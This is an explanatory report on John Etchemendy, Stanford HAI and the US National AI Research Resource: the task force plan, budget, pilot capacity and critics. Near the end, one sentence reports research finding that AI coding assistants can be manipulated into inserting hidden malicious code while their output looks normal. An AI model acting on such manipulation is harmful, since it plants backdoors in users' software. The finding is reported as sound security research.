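# John Etchemendy, Stanford HAI and the National AI Research Resource: the task force, the pilot and the CREATE AI Act

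## What did Etchemendy and Stanford HAI ask for, and why?

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a United States government programme that gives university and other public-interest researchers computing power, data and tools for work on artificial intelligence. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, opened a pilot in January 2024 and set up an operations center in September 2026 to turn the pilot into a lasting programme. Two Stanford professors, the philosopher John Etchemendy and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, were among the first to ask for such a programme, which they called the National Research Cloud.

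In AI, "compute" means the processing power used to train and run models. It comes mainly from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, and researchers measure it in GPUs or hours of GPU time. Training a leading model can occupy thousands of GPUs for months.

Congress listed computing first when it defined the NAIRR in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code. The Act describes a system that gives researchers and students in all scientific fields access to computing resources, located together with AI-ready public data sets from government and other sources, along with teaching tools and user support.

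### The call of 2019–2020

Etchemendy was Stanford's twelfth and longest-serving provost, or chief academic officer, according to Stanford HAI's *John Etchemendy*. In 2019 he, Li and the computer scientists Chris Manning and James Landay founded the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which he and Li then co-directed.

Stanford HAI's pages list Etchemendy under different titles for the same event on 31 October 2023. *Legislation Will Bolster Public Sector AI Research* (2023) lists him as co-director, while *Unlocking Public Sector AI Innovation* (2023) lists him as senior fellow, probably because someone updated the second page later. Landay now directs the institute, and Etchemendy continues as a senior fellow and advisor, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026).

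The pages also date the call differently. Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)* puts it in 2019, while its *How to Build a National AI Research Resource* (2021) puts it in early 2020. Etchemendy and Li's *National AI Research Resource* (Stanford HAI, 28 March 2020) explains the difference. HAI had begun in 2019 to gather the presidents and provosts of 22 universities, all among the country's top 30 for computer science, behind a joint letter to the President and Congress. When the pandemic arrived, HAI held the letter back, and the two co-directors published the call themselves.

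They first asked for a government-led task force, with members from government, universities and industry, to establish the cloud. The cloud would offer academics affordable high-end computing, secure access to large government data sets, and experts to help them use both.

Representatives Eshoo, Gonzalez and Sherrill introduced the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* on 4 June 2020. MeriTalk SLG reported in *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act* that a group of prominent universities supported the bill. By December, Congress had passed the task force provision as part of the National AI Initiative Act. HAI counts this as its own success, and the order of events is consistent with that, but large technology companies also backed the project in the summer of 2020.

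The law required NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to appoint a task force of twelve experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations. They were to judge whether a national resource was feasible and advisable, and to draw up a roadmap for it. Li took one of the university seats. The White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021) lists the members, and Etchemendy is not among them. Others at HAI worked on the design from outside. Russell Wald, then the institute's director of policy, and the law professor Daniel Ho taught a course in which students prepared a report for the task force.

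### Etchemendy's argument

Etchemendy and Stanford HAI argued that universities lack the compute and data for research on the most capable AI models, so only companies can do it. As a result, they said, researchers who want to do this work leave universities, and research that would benefit the public but earn no profit doesn't get done.

In the 2020 text, Etchemendy and Li illustrated the cost with Google's chatbot Meena. Google had spent nearly $1.5 million on computing to train it, more than most companies could afford for one project, let alone a professor. They added that industry or government held most of the data. In Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research*, Etchemendy argued that researchers at colleges in states such as Kansas had no means of doing such work. He thought a national effort to supply compute and data, with privacy protected, would benefit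 society at large.

He made this case more fully at the October 2023 event, where he also urged Congress to put the NAIRR into law. He argued that scarce computing and data threaten the kind of breakthrough that universities are known for. The shortage, he said, leaves the frontier "exclusively in the hands of the most resourced", by which he meant mainly companies, and he warned of a brain drain from universities.

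### How large is the gap in compute?

At the same event, Li said she knew of no university in the country, and possibly none in the world, with more than 1,000 GPUs, while training ChatGPT took tens of thousands.

Li's 2023 claim is no longer true. Harvard's Kempner Institute planned to expand its cluster to 1,144 GPUs in spring 2026, according to *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026). The University of Texas at Austin passed 5,000 in late 2025, according to *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* (UT Austin News, 2025). Most of the Texas GPUs were bound for Horizon, a supercomputer that NSF pays for, and the university reserves a little over 1,000 for its own generative AI center. If one counts only GPUs reserved for a university's own researchers, two of the best-equipped campuses in America have just passed Li's threshold.

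Industry's computing capacity kept growing in the meantime. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the institute's yearly collection of AI statistics, puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 GPUs. Even if each Texas chip counts as three H100s, the whole university has less than 0.1 percent of that capacity.

The typical academic has far less computing power than researchers at Texas or Harvard. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. This is the best evidence for Etchemendy's remark about Kansas, and it suggests a gap within academia as well as between academia and industry. In one recent year, research spending at the 90th percentile of computing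 departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending near the bottom barely changed.

Allen and Taufer also report who used the shared national computers that academics could already apply to use. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the top research tier, made up about 71% of the users and took roughly three-quarters of the computing time. This is awkward for the proposed remedy, because it suggests that opening a machine to everyone does not ensure that everyone uses it. A defender of the NAIRR can answer that this is why the legal definition includes training and user support, which a college without its own computing staff needs at least as much as GPUs.

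### Has industry taken the frontier?

Companies build far more of the notable AI models than universities do. The AI Index uses a list of notable models from the research group Epoch AI, which selects them for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for high citation rates. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, companies produced 87, universities produced one, and the two jointly produced five. Epoch AI curates the list by hand, so industry's exact share (91.6%) deserves less weight than the wide gap between companies and universities.

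Etchemendy's "exclusively" goes too far for research in the ordinary sense. Universities produced 68% of the 2024 AI publications whose authors' affiliation is known, and they still account for more of the hundred most-cited papers each year than any other sector. Industry's count in that top hundred fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Some of the fall may reflect secrecy, since the leading companies now disclose much less about their systems, and other researchers can't cite results that a company keeps to itself. But universities still produce many ideas that other researchers build on.

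### Does academic research need that much compute?

This is the most serious doubt about the argument, and there is now some data on it. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language AI. They measured each paper's computing capability by multiplying the number of GPUs it reported by the chip's peak speed. For 2020–2023, the top fifth of papers by this measure accounted for 84–90% of all the reported computing capability but only 27–32% of the citations. After adjustment for topic, year and other factors, ten times the hardware was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking, and hardware explained almost none of the remaining variation between papers.

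The median 2025 paper that reported its hardware used about 1,250 trillion operations per second at peak, equivalent to four Nvidia A100 chips. The typical academic in the 2024 survey could also get four GPUs, so a lot of publishable research evidently fits on the machines academics already have.

This evidence has limits. Only 5,360 of the papers named both the type and the number of their GPUs, and projects that professors gave up for lack of GPUs produced no papers to count. Researchers also choose topics to suit their machines. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, a 2025 study of work on the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, finds a stronger link. It reports that the number of papers rises with total processing power, most clearly in industry, and that more compute seems to help a paper's citations without guaranteeing them.

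Better training methods can make up for some of the lack of scale. The AI Index cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because its developers carefully selected and cleaned the training data. But even models of that size aren't trained from scratch on four GPUs.

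The best reply to the doubt is that a public resource lets researchers study AI independently of the companies. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and the AI Index warns that this limits outsiders' ability to reproduce results or check claims about safety. Scholars without access to a company's training process have to train a model themselves to learn how training produces a certain behaviour. Some questions require hundreds of GPUs, and this need seems a sounder reason for a public resource than the hope of matching the companies' largest models. At Harvard, the researcher Kianté Brantley expects the bigger cluster to allow large-scale training of models that reason at length, which would let researchers study far more capable AI agents.

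### Would more compute keep researchers in universities?

The figures supported Etchemendy when he warned of a brain drain in 2023. Of the new AI PhDs of 2022 in the United States and Canada whose employer was known, 77% went to industry. That share fell to 65% in 2024, according to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index. The number going to companies hardly changed (280 in 2022, 288 in 2024), while the number staying in academia rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI now concludes that the data cast doubt on the story of an exodus.

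The NAIRR probably explains little of this. The academic count had already reached 103 in 2023, before the pilot opened. The larger jump came in 2024, but a programme in its first year had little time to influence anyone's choice of job. If anything, the figures show young researchers choosing universities while the compute gap was still wide. But they do not cover professors and senior researchers who leave mid-career, who were part of Li's concern about "incredible researchers having to leave academia" to do the work they loved.

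Li listed higher salaries and perks, as well as greater resources, among the attractions of industry, and a public computing programme cannot change salaries or perks. Her answer was that better resources, above all a national store of government data, would draw in people who want to make discoveries for the public good. That is plausible for people who would accept a professor's salary but not being limited to four GPUs. The number of such people is unknown, and the PhD figures do not show how many left for higher pay and how many for better computing resources.

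### Does public-interest research suffer?

The evidence here is mostly anecdotal, because nobody can count studies that never took place. Li described a project that used cameras to improve care in a Stanford hospital's intensive care units. Her team ran short of storage and had to delete video recorded while patients were out of the room. Russ Altman, an associate director of HAI, argued that drug companies depend on universities to study the basic biology of disease, because the work is too broad and too slow for a firm with quarterly targets.

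Etchemendy and Li's own examples from 2020 relied on government data. They imagined researchers using records from Medicare, the military's health programme and the Veterans Administration to improve health and cut healthcare costs, and using government weather data to forecast crop yields and dangerous storms. A project on Medicare records may need only modest computing, but it cannot start until an agency agrees to share the records and someone has made them safe to use. For work like that, the request for data matters more than the request for GPUs.

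## What did the task force tell Congress to build?

The task force recommended building the NAIRR as a national network, at a cost of about $2.6 billion over six years. Federal agencies would pay for it. Universities, government laboratories and companies would supply the machines, and an organisation outside government would run the network from day to day. The NAIRR Task Force sent this plan to the President and Congress in January 2023 in its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023).

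### Who wrote the plan

NSF and the White House science office launched the twelve-member task force in June 2021, and each supplied a co-chair. Li's fellow members included Andrew Moore, who headed AI at Google Cloud, and Dan Stanzione, who directed a university supercomputer center, the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Both helped write a plan that could bring their employers business.

The task force held 11 public meetings, consulted 65 experts and invited written comments twice, receiving 84 responses the first time. Its interim report of May 2022 proposed a board of governors to oversee the organisation running the NAIRR. The final report dropped the board because a committee of federal agencies would already be in charge, and two supervisors might give conflicting orders.

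### How the NAIRR would work

The members considered handing everything to a single federal agency. That would have made responsibility clear, but they expected one agency to put its own mission first and neglect researchers whom other agencies fund. They borrowed a model from the national facilities for X-ray and neutron research, where one agency looks after the core and others help to plan and pay for the rest. The plan has five parts:

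- NSF would be the administrative home and pay for the core operation. A majority of the task force chose it, not all of the members, mainly for its ties to researchers and its experience in funding shared computing.
- A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the strategy and select the suppliers.
- A program management office inside NSF, with eight to ten federal staff, would carry out the committee's decisions and supervise the operator.
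- The operator, or "operating entity", would be a non-government organisation or a consortium. It would build the website through which users reach the NAIRR, share out computing time, write the rules and help users, but it would not run all the hardware itself.
- Resource providers, at least 18 of them once the system was complete, would supply the computing, data, software and training.

The task force called this arrangement "federated". Each provider would keep control of its own machines but follow common rules, so that a researcher could log in once and find everything in one place. Someone who needed about $1,000 worth of computing, enough for a class for a semester, would fill in a simple form and get an answer from the operator's staff within two weeks. Panels of researchers would judge larger requests every quarter. Agencies could also award computing time with their research grants.

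The network would have two zones, NAIRR-Open for ordinary research and teaching and NAIRR-Secure for legally protected data such as health records. NAIRR-Secure's operators would approve each project and user and check what researchers took out. The task force expected the first users to get only open data, because the legal work on sensitive data takes longer. The Medicare and veterans' records that Etchemendy and Li had in mind in 2020 would therefore not be available at first.

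The schedule had four phases. In the first year, Congress would provide the money and NSF would choose the operator. The operator would then hire staff and write its rules while the agencies picked the first providers. Researchers would start work in the third phase, no later than 21 months after the launch. The fourth phase was steady operation, which the task force expected by the fourth year.

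Because 21 months is a long wait, the report adds an optional pilot. The government would pay existing computing centers and data services for extra capacity and invite AI researchers to apply to use it. The pilot would have temporary management and would wind down once the full NAIRR was running. NSF started the pilot in January 2024, before Congress had acted on the rest of the plan.

### What it would cost

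| | Per year | Six years |
|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating entity | $60 million ($70 million in the first year) | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $30 million |
| Total | $440 million ($450 million in the first year) | $2.65 billion |

The report rounds the total down to $2.6 billion. Agencies would spend the providers' share in rounds of $750 million every two years, and each round's equipment would serve for six years. Once three rounds were in place, a third of the equipment would be replaced every two years.

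The task force started its estimate with what one unnamed federal agency had spent on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021. Researchers had asked for more computing time than the agency could offer. The task force calculated that meeting this demand would have cost a little over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or $53 million per 1,000 users. It then raised the figure to allow for data, software and training, and for the field's rapid growth.

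The $2.6 billion is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the report doesn't show how it got from $1 billion to $2.25 billion, and its assumptions about users don't fit together well. At $53,000 a head, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 people, even if all of it went on computing. Yet the report mentions up to 150,000 users in its capacity target for the finished system. Either the average user would get much less than the 19,000 did, or the task force was counting on cheaper hardware. It left falling GPU prices and inflation out of the budget, so the same money might well buy more computing than the estimate implies.

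### How much computing would that buy?

The task force set a target of 48–60 million hours a year on four-GPU machines for the resource's first stage of operation. Providing 50 million hours would take about 5,700 of these machines, or almost 23,000 GPUs, running day and night. Li knew of no university with more than 1,000 GPUs.

The report describes two ways to divide the 50 million hours. The simpler one gives 50,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours each, enough to run one four-GPU machine for six weeks. The typical academic in the 2024 survey could already use about four GPUs at a time, so an even split would mainly help people who have fewer, or who need many GPUs for a short time.

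The other way gives 1,000 machine-hours each to 25,000 people and sets aside the rest for up to 40 teams a year working on the scale of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The 25,000 people use 25 million machine-hours, which leaves another 25 million for the teams. With 40 teams, each gets 625,000 machine-hours, or 2.5 million GPU-hours, enough to keep 1,000 GPUs busy for about three and a half months. This option does far more to close the gap that Etchemendy complained of, but it serves half as many people.

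Capacity would later triple, to 140–180 million hours. The report dates this to near the end of the second year, which can't be right if funding comes every two years and each round buys only a third of the full system. The fifth year is a more plausible date for full capacity.

The task force also wanted at least one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion parameters. That was ambitious for a public machine, but the report itself shows that the largest models were already bigger. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, but Google built a model with 1.6 trillion in 2021, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence soon followed with one of 1.75 trillion.

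By 2026 neither target was close to the frontier. The AI Index's comparison of OLMo with Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, implies that Grok 4 has nearly three trillion parameters, about 16 times as many as GPT-3. Recent models are also trained on far more data than GPT-3 was, so the gap in computing is wider than the gap in size. The gap for the newest models is hard to estimate because companies publish little about the models' size. A GPT-3-sized project would still be large enough for independent research on how training shapes a model.

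### Stanford's blueprint

HAI had published its own design while the task force was at work. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021) presented the results of the Stanford course that Ho and Wald helped teach. Etchemendy took part as an outside expert and reviewed the whole draft, but he was not an author.

The main choice was whether to build public machines or rent from cloud companies, and the blueprint was more favorable to public machines than Etchemendy had been. He had told the magazine *Science* that the cloud companies were "doing the innovation" and that a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake" because it would be "obsolete within a few years". He is quoted in a critical comment by the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology. Ho and colleagues granted that the cloud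 was quick to set up and familiar to AI researchers, but found that owning hardware costs less than renting when people use it almost continuously. They recommended paying for cloud time immediately and testing public machines alongside it.

The task force's plan to renew a third of the equipment every two years largely addresses Etchemendy's worry about obsolescence. The excess demand in its budget figures also suggests that public machines would rarely stand idle, and owning them is cheaper only if they are kept busy.

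The blueprint advised starting with government data that pose little privacy risk. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National AI Research Resource* (2021), Ho gave the example of images from the government's Landsat satellites. The government used to charge around $600 per image but made the images free in 2008. By one estimate, they now bring $3–4 billion a year in economic benefits. The blueprint left veterans' and tax records for the long term, much as the task force later did.

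The blueprint also advised against making the resource a federal agency, because the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies share personal data with each other. The task force likewise recommended an operator outside government, but it emphasized the operator's freedom to hire experts and sign contracts.

### What the task force took from HAI

HAI was pleased with the interim report. In *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations*, Ho, King and colleagues (2022) wrote that most of it closely matched their blueprint, and they asked for some changes. The final report partly adopted those changes.

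| HAI's request, July 2022 | Final report, January 2023 |
|---|---|
| Admit only university researchers for the first three years | No. Nonprofits, federal agencies and small firms with federal grants also qualify, though academics have priority |
| Pay for cloud services now and build public machines for the long run | Partly. The plan uses both, but sets no goal of moving from one to the other |
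| Give everyone a basic allowance and review only larger requests | Mostly. Staff check small requests quickly and panels review large ones |
| Require an ethics statement with larger requests | Left open. The operator and an ethics board would write the criteria |
| Set up a way to handle complaints about unethical research | Yes. The ethics board would deal with them |

The matches don't prove that HAI caused them. Li sat on the task force, which also had dozens of other submissions to draw on, and some of these ideas, such as a lighter review for small requests, are common sense.

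HAI and the task force disagreed over whether small companies should have access to the NAIRR. HAI argued that companies weren't the ones short of computing, and that including small firms would delay the launch and force the NAIRR to judge which commercial research served the public. The task force saw startups as part of the research community it wanted to widen.

Wald and King assessed the final report in Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). Wald was happiest about the ethics board, which he said HAI had proposed. He mainly regretted that the report included too little about the kinds of computing on offer. He said HAI had found that federal machines in continuous use were seven times cheaper than subsidised cloud time, so the NAIRR should rely more on them as it matured. If the ratio is even roughly right, the split between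 cloud and public machines matters more to researchers than modest changes in the total budget. King wanted to know how the NAIRR would protect people whose records it held, and where the government would find the specialists to run it.

Wald wrongly said that small businesses with federal funding would have access "only at limited levels" and for research in the public interest. The report applies that limit to other private companies and counts federally funded small businesses among the main users, so the task force had moved further from HAI's position than he suggested.

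### Would it strengthen the cloud companies?

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society made the sharpest objection in October 2021, before the task force had settled on a design. They argued that only the big technology companies could supply enough computing in the short or medium term, so a programme meant to loosen those companies' hold on AI would pay them to expand. They said it would also tie researchers to the companies' software and make the companies harder to regulate. The institutes cited Etchemendy's remark about the cloud as an open admission of what talk of "public-private partnerships" only implied.

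They urged the task force to drop shared infrastructure. They said the money would do more good as scholarships, support for research on AI's social effects, and posts in federal agencies for people who study those effects. They also wanted a pause until someone had solved the privacy problems of sharing government data.

Ho and colleagues at HAI conceded part of this, writing that the resource would not shift the concentration of power in the technology industry and was no substitute for antitrust law. They disclosed that HAI received money and cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. They said these donors had no part in the work, and the advice to invest in public machines hardly served the donors' interests.

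Cloud companies liked the idea. The institutes quoted an Amazon executive who praised the proposal while recommending Amazon's cloud. The news site FedScoop reported that IBM told the government it favoured a federated mix of cloud and other computing.

The federated design addresses much of the objection. Universities and national laboratories can compete for the money, no single award may exceed $200 million, and each round must fund at least six providers. Every provider would run a standard package of open-source software, which would make it easier to leave any one of them. The publicly funded Horizon supercomputer in Texas also contradicts the claim that only the technology giants could supply the computing. Even if cloud companies received the full $375 million a year, that would be only 0.4 percent of the $93.5 billion that private investors put into AI in 2021.

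The objection about dependence on companies is harder to dismiss than the one about subsidy. The plan sets no limit on the share of the money that may go to commercial clouds, and it calls for the operator to negotiate contracts with them early on. Some of the government's most useful data is already on commercial clouds. The National Institutes of Health keep over 36 petabytes of genetic data on two of them, and researchers tend to rent computing where the data is because moving files of that size is slow. The two main open-source tools for building AI models, TensorFlow and PyTorch, also came from companies. A firm minimum share for public machines would have answered the objection better and given Wald the shift towards federal computing that he wanted.

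The design did not win over critics such as Sarah Myers West, who had signed the 2021 comment. She was still sceptical of the programme's goals when she spoke to the public radio show Marketplace after the pilot had begun (*Who benefits from a national AI program?*, 2024).

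## What has the pilot delivered, and what has NSF built from it?

The pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026, according to NSF. That month, NSF set up an operations center to make the programme last. The pilot runs on existing public machines and gifts from companies. Both the pilot and the center are far smaller than what the task force had in mind.

### How the pilot began

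In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot. NSF opened it on 24 January 2024, a year after the task force sent its plan to Congress. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* lists ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations as the first partners. Axios reported that the pilot would last two years and that NSF expected to support 25–50 projects at first.

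NSF kept the task force's split between open research and a secure zone for sensitive data. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy jointly lead the secure zone. NSF also added a group to make the partners' software work together and another for teaching.

### Who can use it, and how

The pilot gives people access to computers, data, software and AI models, but it doesn't pay for salaries or other research costs, which users fund from other sources. Katie Antypas, who directs the NSF office responsible for the pilot, counted eleven federal agencies that fund the pilot's users, along with foundations and nonprofits (*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, 2025).

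Researchers and teachers based in the United States can apply through the pilot's website. Some open data sets and models need no application. Under the NAIRR Pilot's 2024 instructions, applicants for a full-scale project describe the work in no more than three pages, and staff from several participating sites review it. Researchers can also ask for a smaller start-up award, and teachers have a separate form for classroom use. The first call favoured work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

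Providers can attach their own conditions. Anthropic offered its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change, and OpenAI reserved most of its credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and AI's effects on society. A researcher with a different topic has to apply to another donor or for time on the public machines.

### Who gave what

NSF publishes dollar values for seven of the gifts from outside government. These total about $57 million, 87 percent of it from Nvidia and Microsoft.

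| Donor | Main contribution | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Computing on its own cloud ($24 million), software and training | $30 million |
| Microsoft | Credits for its Azure cloud | $20 million |
| Datavant | Tools for linking records while protecting privacy | $2.6 million |
| Vocareum | Online notebooks and cloud computing for 20,000 students | $2.4 million |
| OpenAI | Credits and accounts for its models | Up to $1.25 million |
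| Omidyar Network | Computing and staff time | $500,000 |
| OpenMined | Cloud credits for work on sensitive data | Up to $500,000 |
| Voltage Park | One million GPU-hours | None given |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours towards a model for science | None given |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects | None given |

The companies presumably valued their gifts at list prices, so the gifts probably cost them less than the stated $57 million. Even at face value, that total, given over more than two years, is only 15 percent of what the task force wanted to spend on resource providers in one year.

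The AI Now Institute and Data & Society had feared that the NAIRR would pay large technology companies to expand. In the pilot, the companies have donated computing, which weakens that objection. Their other worry, that researchers would come to depend on the companies, still applies. By the end of March 2025, 172 projects were using industry resources and 266 were using agency resources, including some that used both. Antypas called the partnership "VERY advantageous" because it offers far more variety than public machines alone. But a company can stop donating, and researchers who have built their work on its platform would then have to pay or move to another one.

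The federal agencies gave time on their machines, expertise and a good deal of data, including weather and ocean data, the 2022 Census of Agriculture and patent records. Researchers could use some of this for the crop and storm forecasts that Etchemendy and Li imagined in 2020. Health records are harder to get. The Department of Veterans Affairs offered training and advice, with no mention of patient records, and the agency that runs Medicare is not a partner, but the National Institutes of Health provides some controlled-access medical data. Antypas listed access to trusted data as one of the central challenges of the pilot's first year.

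### How fast it grew

*Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) reports that the first call drew more than 150 requests. On 6 May 2024, NSF and the Department of Energy approved 35 of them. Eight of the 35 received time on Energy Department systems, according to the department's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*.

The pilot had 350 approved projects by April 2025. NSF counted more than 400 research teams that September, and Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation* reported nearly 600 projects in December. The figure for September 2026 was over 800. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, gives about 900, probably because that count includes educators as well as research teams. The pilot had also reached 6,000 students by early 2026.

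Fewer than one in four applicants succeeded in the first round. By April 2025 NSF had received more than 600 requests in all, so it had approved a little over half, and some of the rest may still have been under review. The pilot seems to have become easier to get into as more partners joined, although these figures don't show whether successful applicants received all the computing they asked for.

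The pilot now has users in all 50 states. Allen and Taufer found that the top research universities used most of the time on earlier shared computers, and the state count doesn't show whether the pilot has changed that, because a single large university is enough for a state to be counted. A count by type of institution would be more informative.

The task force planned for tens of thousands of users. If each of the 800 projects had ten people, the pilot would have served 8,000 researchers, in addition to the students.

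### How much computing is there?

*The NAIRR Pilot*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives the best independent estimate of the pilot's computing capacity. At full speed, the six computing resources on offer in April 2024 could together perform 3.77 billion billion operations per second, about as many as 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. But 87.5 percent of that came from the Energy Department's Summit supercomputer, which was due to close in October 2024. The other five together matched only about 600 H100s.

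Even these totals overstate the computing the pilot provided for AI, because scientists in other fields use the same machines. CSET therefore also calculated how much AI projects had received: 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which the six resources could have performed in about ten days at full capacity. That would have been enough for a single project to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, but not its successor, GPT-4.

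The 2024 allocations equal roughly 1.2 million GPU-hours on H100s. The task force's target for the first stage was about 200 million GPU-hours a year. The task force probably had slower chips in mind, but even if one H100 does the work of five of them, the pilot had reached only 3 percent of the target. The true share is somewhat higher, because CSET left out the companies' clouds and nearly a quarter of the hours, which NSF had not assigned to a particular machine.

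The supply has grown since then. In 2025 NSF announced Voltage Park's gift of a million H100 hours, almost as much as everything CSET had counted. The NAIRR Pilot's slides from January 2026 list five publicly funded machines with a total of 1,360 H100-class GPUs. That is more than twice the capacity that remained without Summit, but less than 0.01 percent of the AI Index's estimate of the world's AI computing capacity.

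Users notice the shortage of GPUs. Sandra Gesing, who heads an association of research software engineers, told Government Technology that the pilot's staff had responded with tiered allocations and tools that run in a web browser. She added that many researchers don't know which resource would suit them. Antypas's lessons from the first year include the need for faster, more interactive access to computing, and perhaps for consortia for the largest projects. Suggesting consortia amounts to admitting that the pilot can't easily support work at the scale of GPT-3. The task force had wanted to set aside up to half of the computing for work at that scale.

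### What researchers did with it

Two of the first 35 projects were at Stanford, and Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Projects Greenlighted in National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024) describes both. Dorsa Sadigh's robotics group wanted to improve reward functions, which score a robot's actions so that it can learn. It planned to derive them from large data sets and human feedback, using models that handle both images and text. Joey Hejna, a doctoral student in the group, said that good models of this kind usually have at least 7 billion parameters and that the project would have been impossible without NSF's GPU hours.

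The other team, under Kevin Schulman at the medical school, worked on models that analyse video from intensive-care rooms to help doctors and nurses monitor patients. It also planned to use health records to check whether the models' predictions were biased by ethnicity or sex. Li had described similar work at Stanford in 2023.

Middle Tennessee State University is a better example than Stanford of the kind of place Etchemendy had in mind when he spoke of colleges in Kansas. Hongbo Zhang, an assistant professor there, is developing humanoid robots for farm work using about 12,000 processed videos. The project needs more computing than the campus has, so Zhang uses the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center through the pilot. At the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, Feng Liu's group studies how to locate the part of the brain where epileptic seizures start. The group's training runs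 used to take a few weeks on a handful of local GPUs and now take a few days.

Other projects study AI systems themselves, which is the strongest reason for having a public resource. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested AI coding assistants and found a real risk that someone could manipulate them into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. At Northeastern University, the National Deep Inference Fabric will let outside researchers examine the internal computations of large language models, which companies rarely allow on their own systems.

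NSF and Government Technology chose these examples because they went well, so the examples are weak evidence about the typical project. Comparing approved applicants with similar ones who were turned away would be a much better test. The task force had budgeted $5 million a year for outside evaluation, but the evidence on results is mainly NSF's own counts and success stories. CSET's estimate covers only the pilot's capacity.

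### Did the pilot "rebalance the AI ecosystem"?

In May 2024, Stanford HAI quoted Etchemendy as calling the start of the pilot a historic moment and predicting that it would "rebalance the AI ecosystem" by helping researchers who aim to make AI benefit the public. Wald, by then HAI's deputy director, called the pilot a landmark and said that the cost of computing and access to data should not hold back any AI scholar. Li spoke about why they had begun the campaign but did not assess the pilot.

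If Etchemendy meant the balance of computing power, he was wrong. Meta said it would buy 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, 70 times CSET's figure for the whole pilot. Most of the pilot's capacity also came from Summit, which was about to shut down. CSET concluded that the pilot was a significant first step but that its effect on the gap was still unclear.

His words are easier to defend as a claim about people. Several hundred teams, some at universities with little computing of their own, have done research that they might otherwise have dropped or done more slowly. That is a benefit, but "rebalance" is still too strong a word when the companies' computing has grown so much faster than the pilot's.

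A Stanford policy brief from late 2024 was more sober. It argued that no university in the world could build a frontier AI system "on par with industry", as quoted in Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025). The brief also raised the concern, much as Etchemendy had in 2023, that research without commercial value would go undone. Tech Brew doesn't name who wrote it, so the brief isn't evidence that Etchemendy changed his mind.

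### How it survived a change of president

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The pilot continued, probably because it no longer needed the order. NSF already paid for many of the machines, and the companies contributed voluntarily.

The new administration also supported the idea. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its 2026 budget request, NSF promised continued support for the pilot and cited Trump's order on American leadership in AI. The request included $655 million for AI across the agency, slightly more than in 2024, although the White House wanted to cut NSF's total budget by 57 percent. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended creating a lean and sustainable body to operate the NAIRR, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research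 Resource* (2025), the call for proposals to run the new center.

In 2024, one of the pilot's four goals was to increase the diversity of talent. NSF's current list replaces that goal with expanding the AI workforce and puts more emphasis on discovery and American leadership. NSF also now says the NAIRR should serve startups and small businesses, which the task force wanted and HAI did not.

Brandi Geurkink, who directs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that researchers using government computing need safeguards against government interests as well as corporate ones. She had reason to worry, because NSF began cancelling large numbers of grants in April 2025, including some on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). Many of the pilot's users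 pay their staff from federal grants, so a team that lost its grant could still have computing time but no staff to use it.

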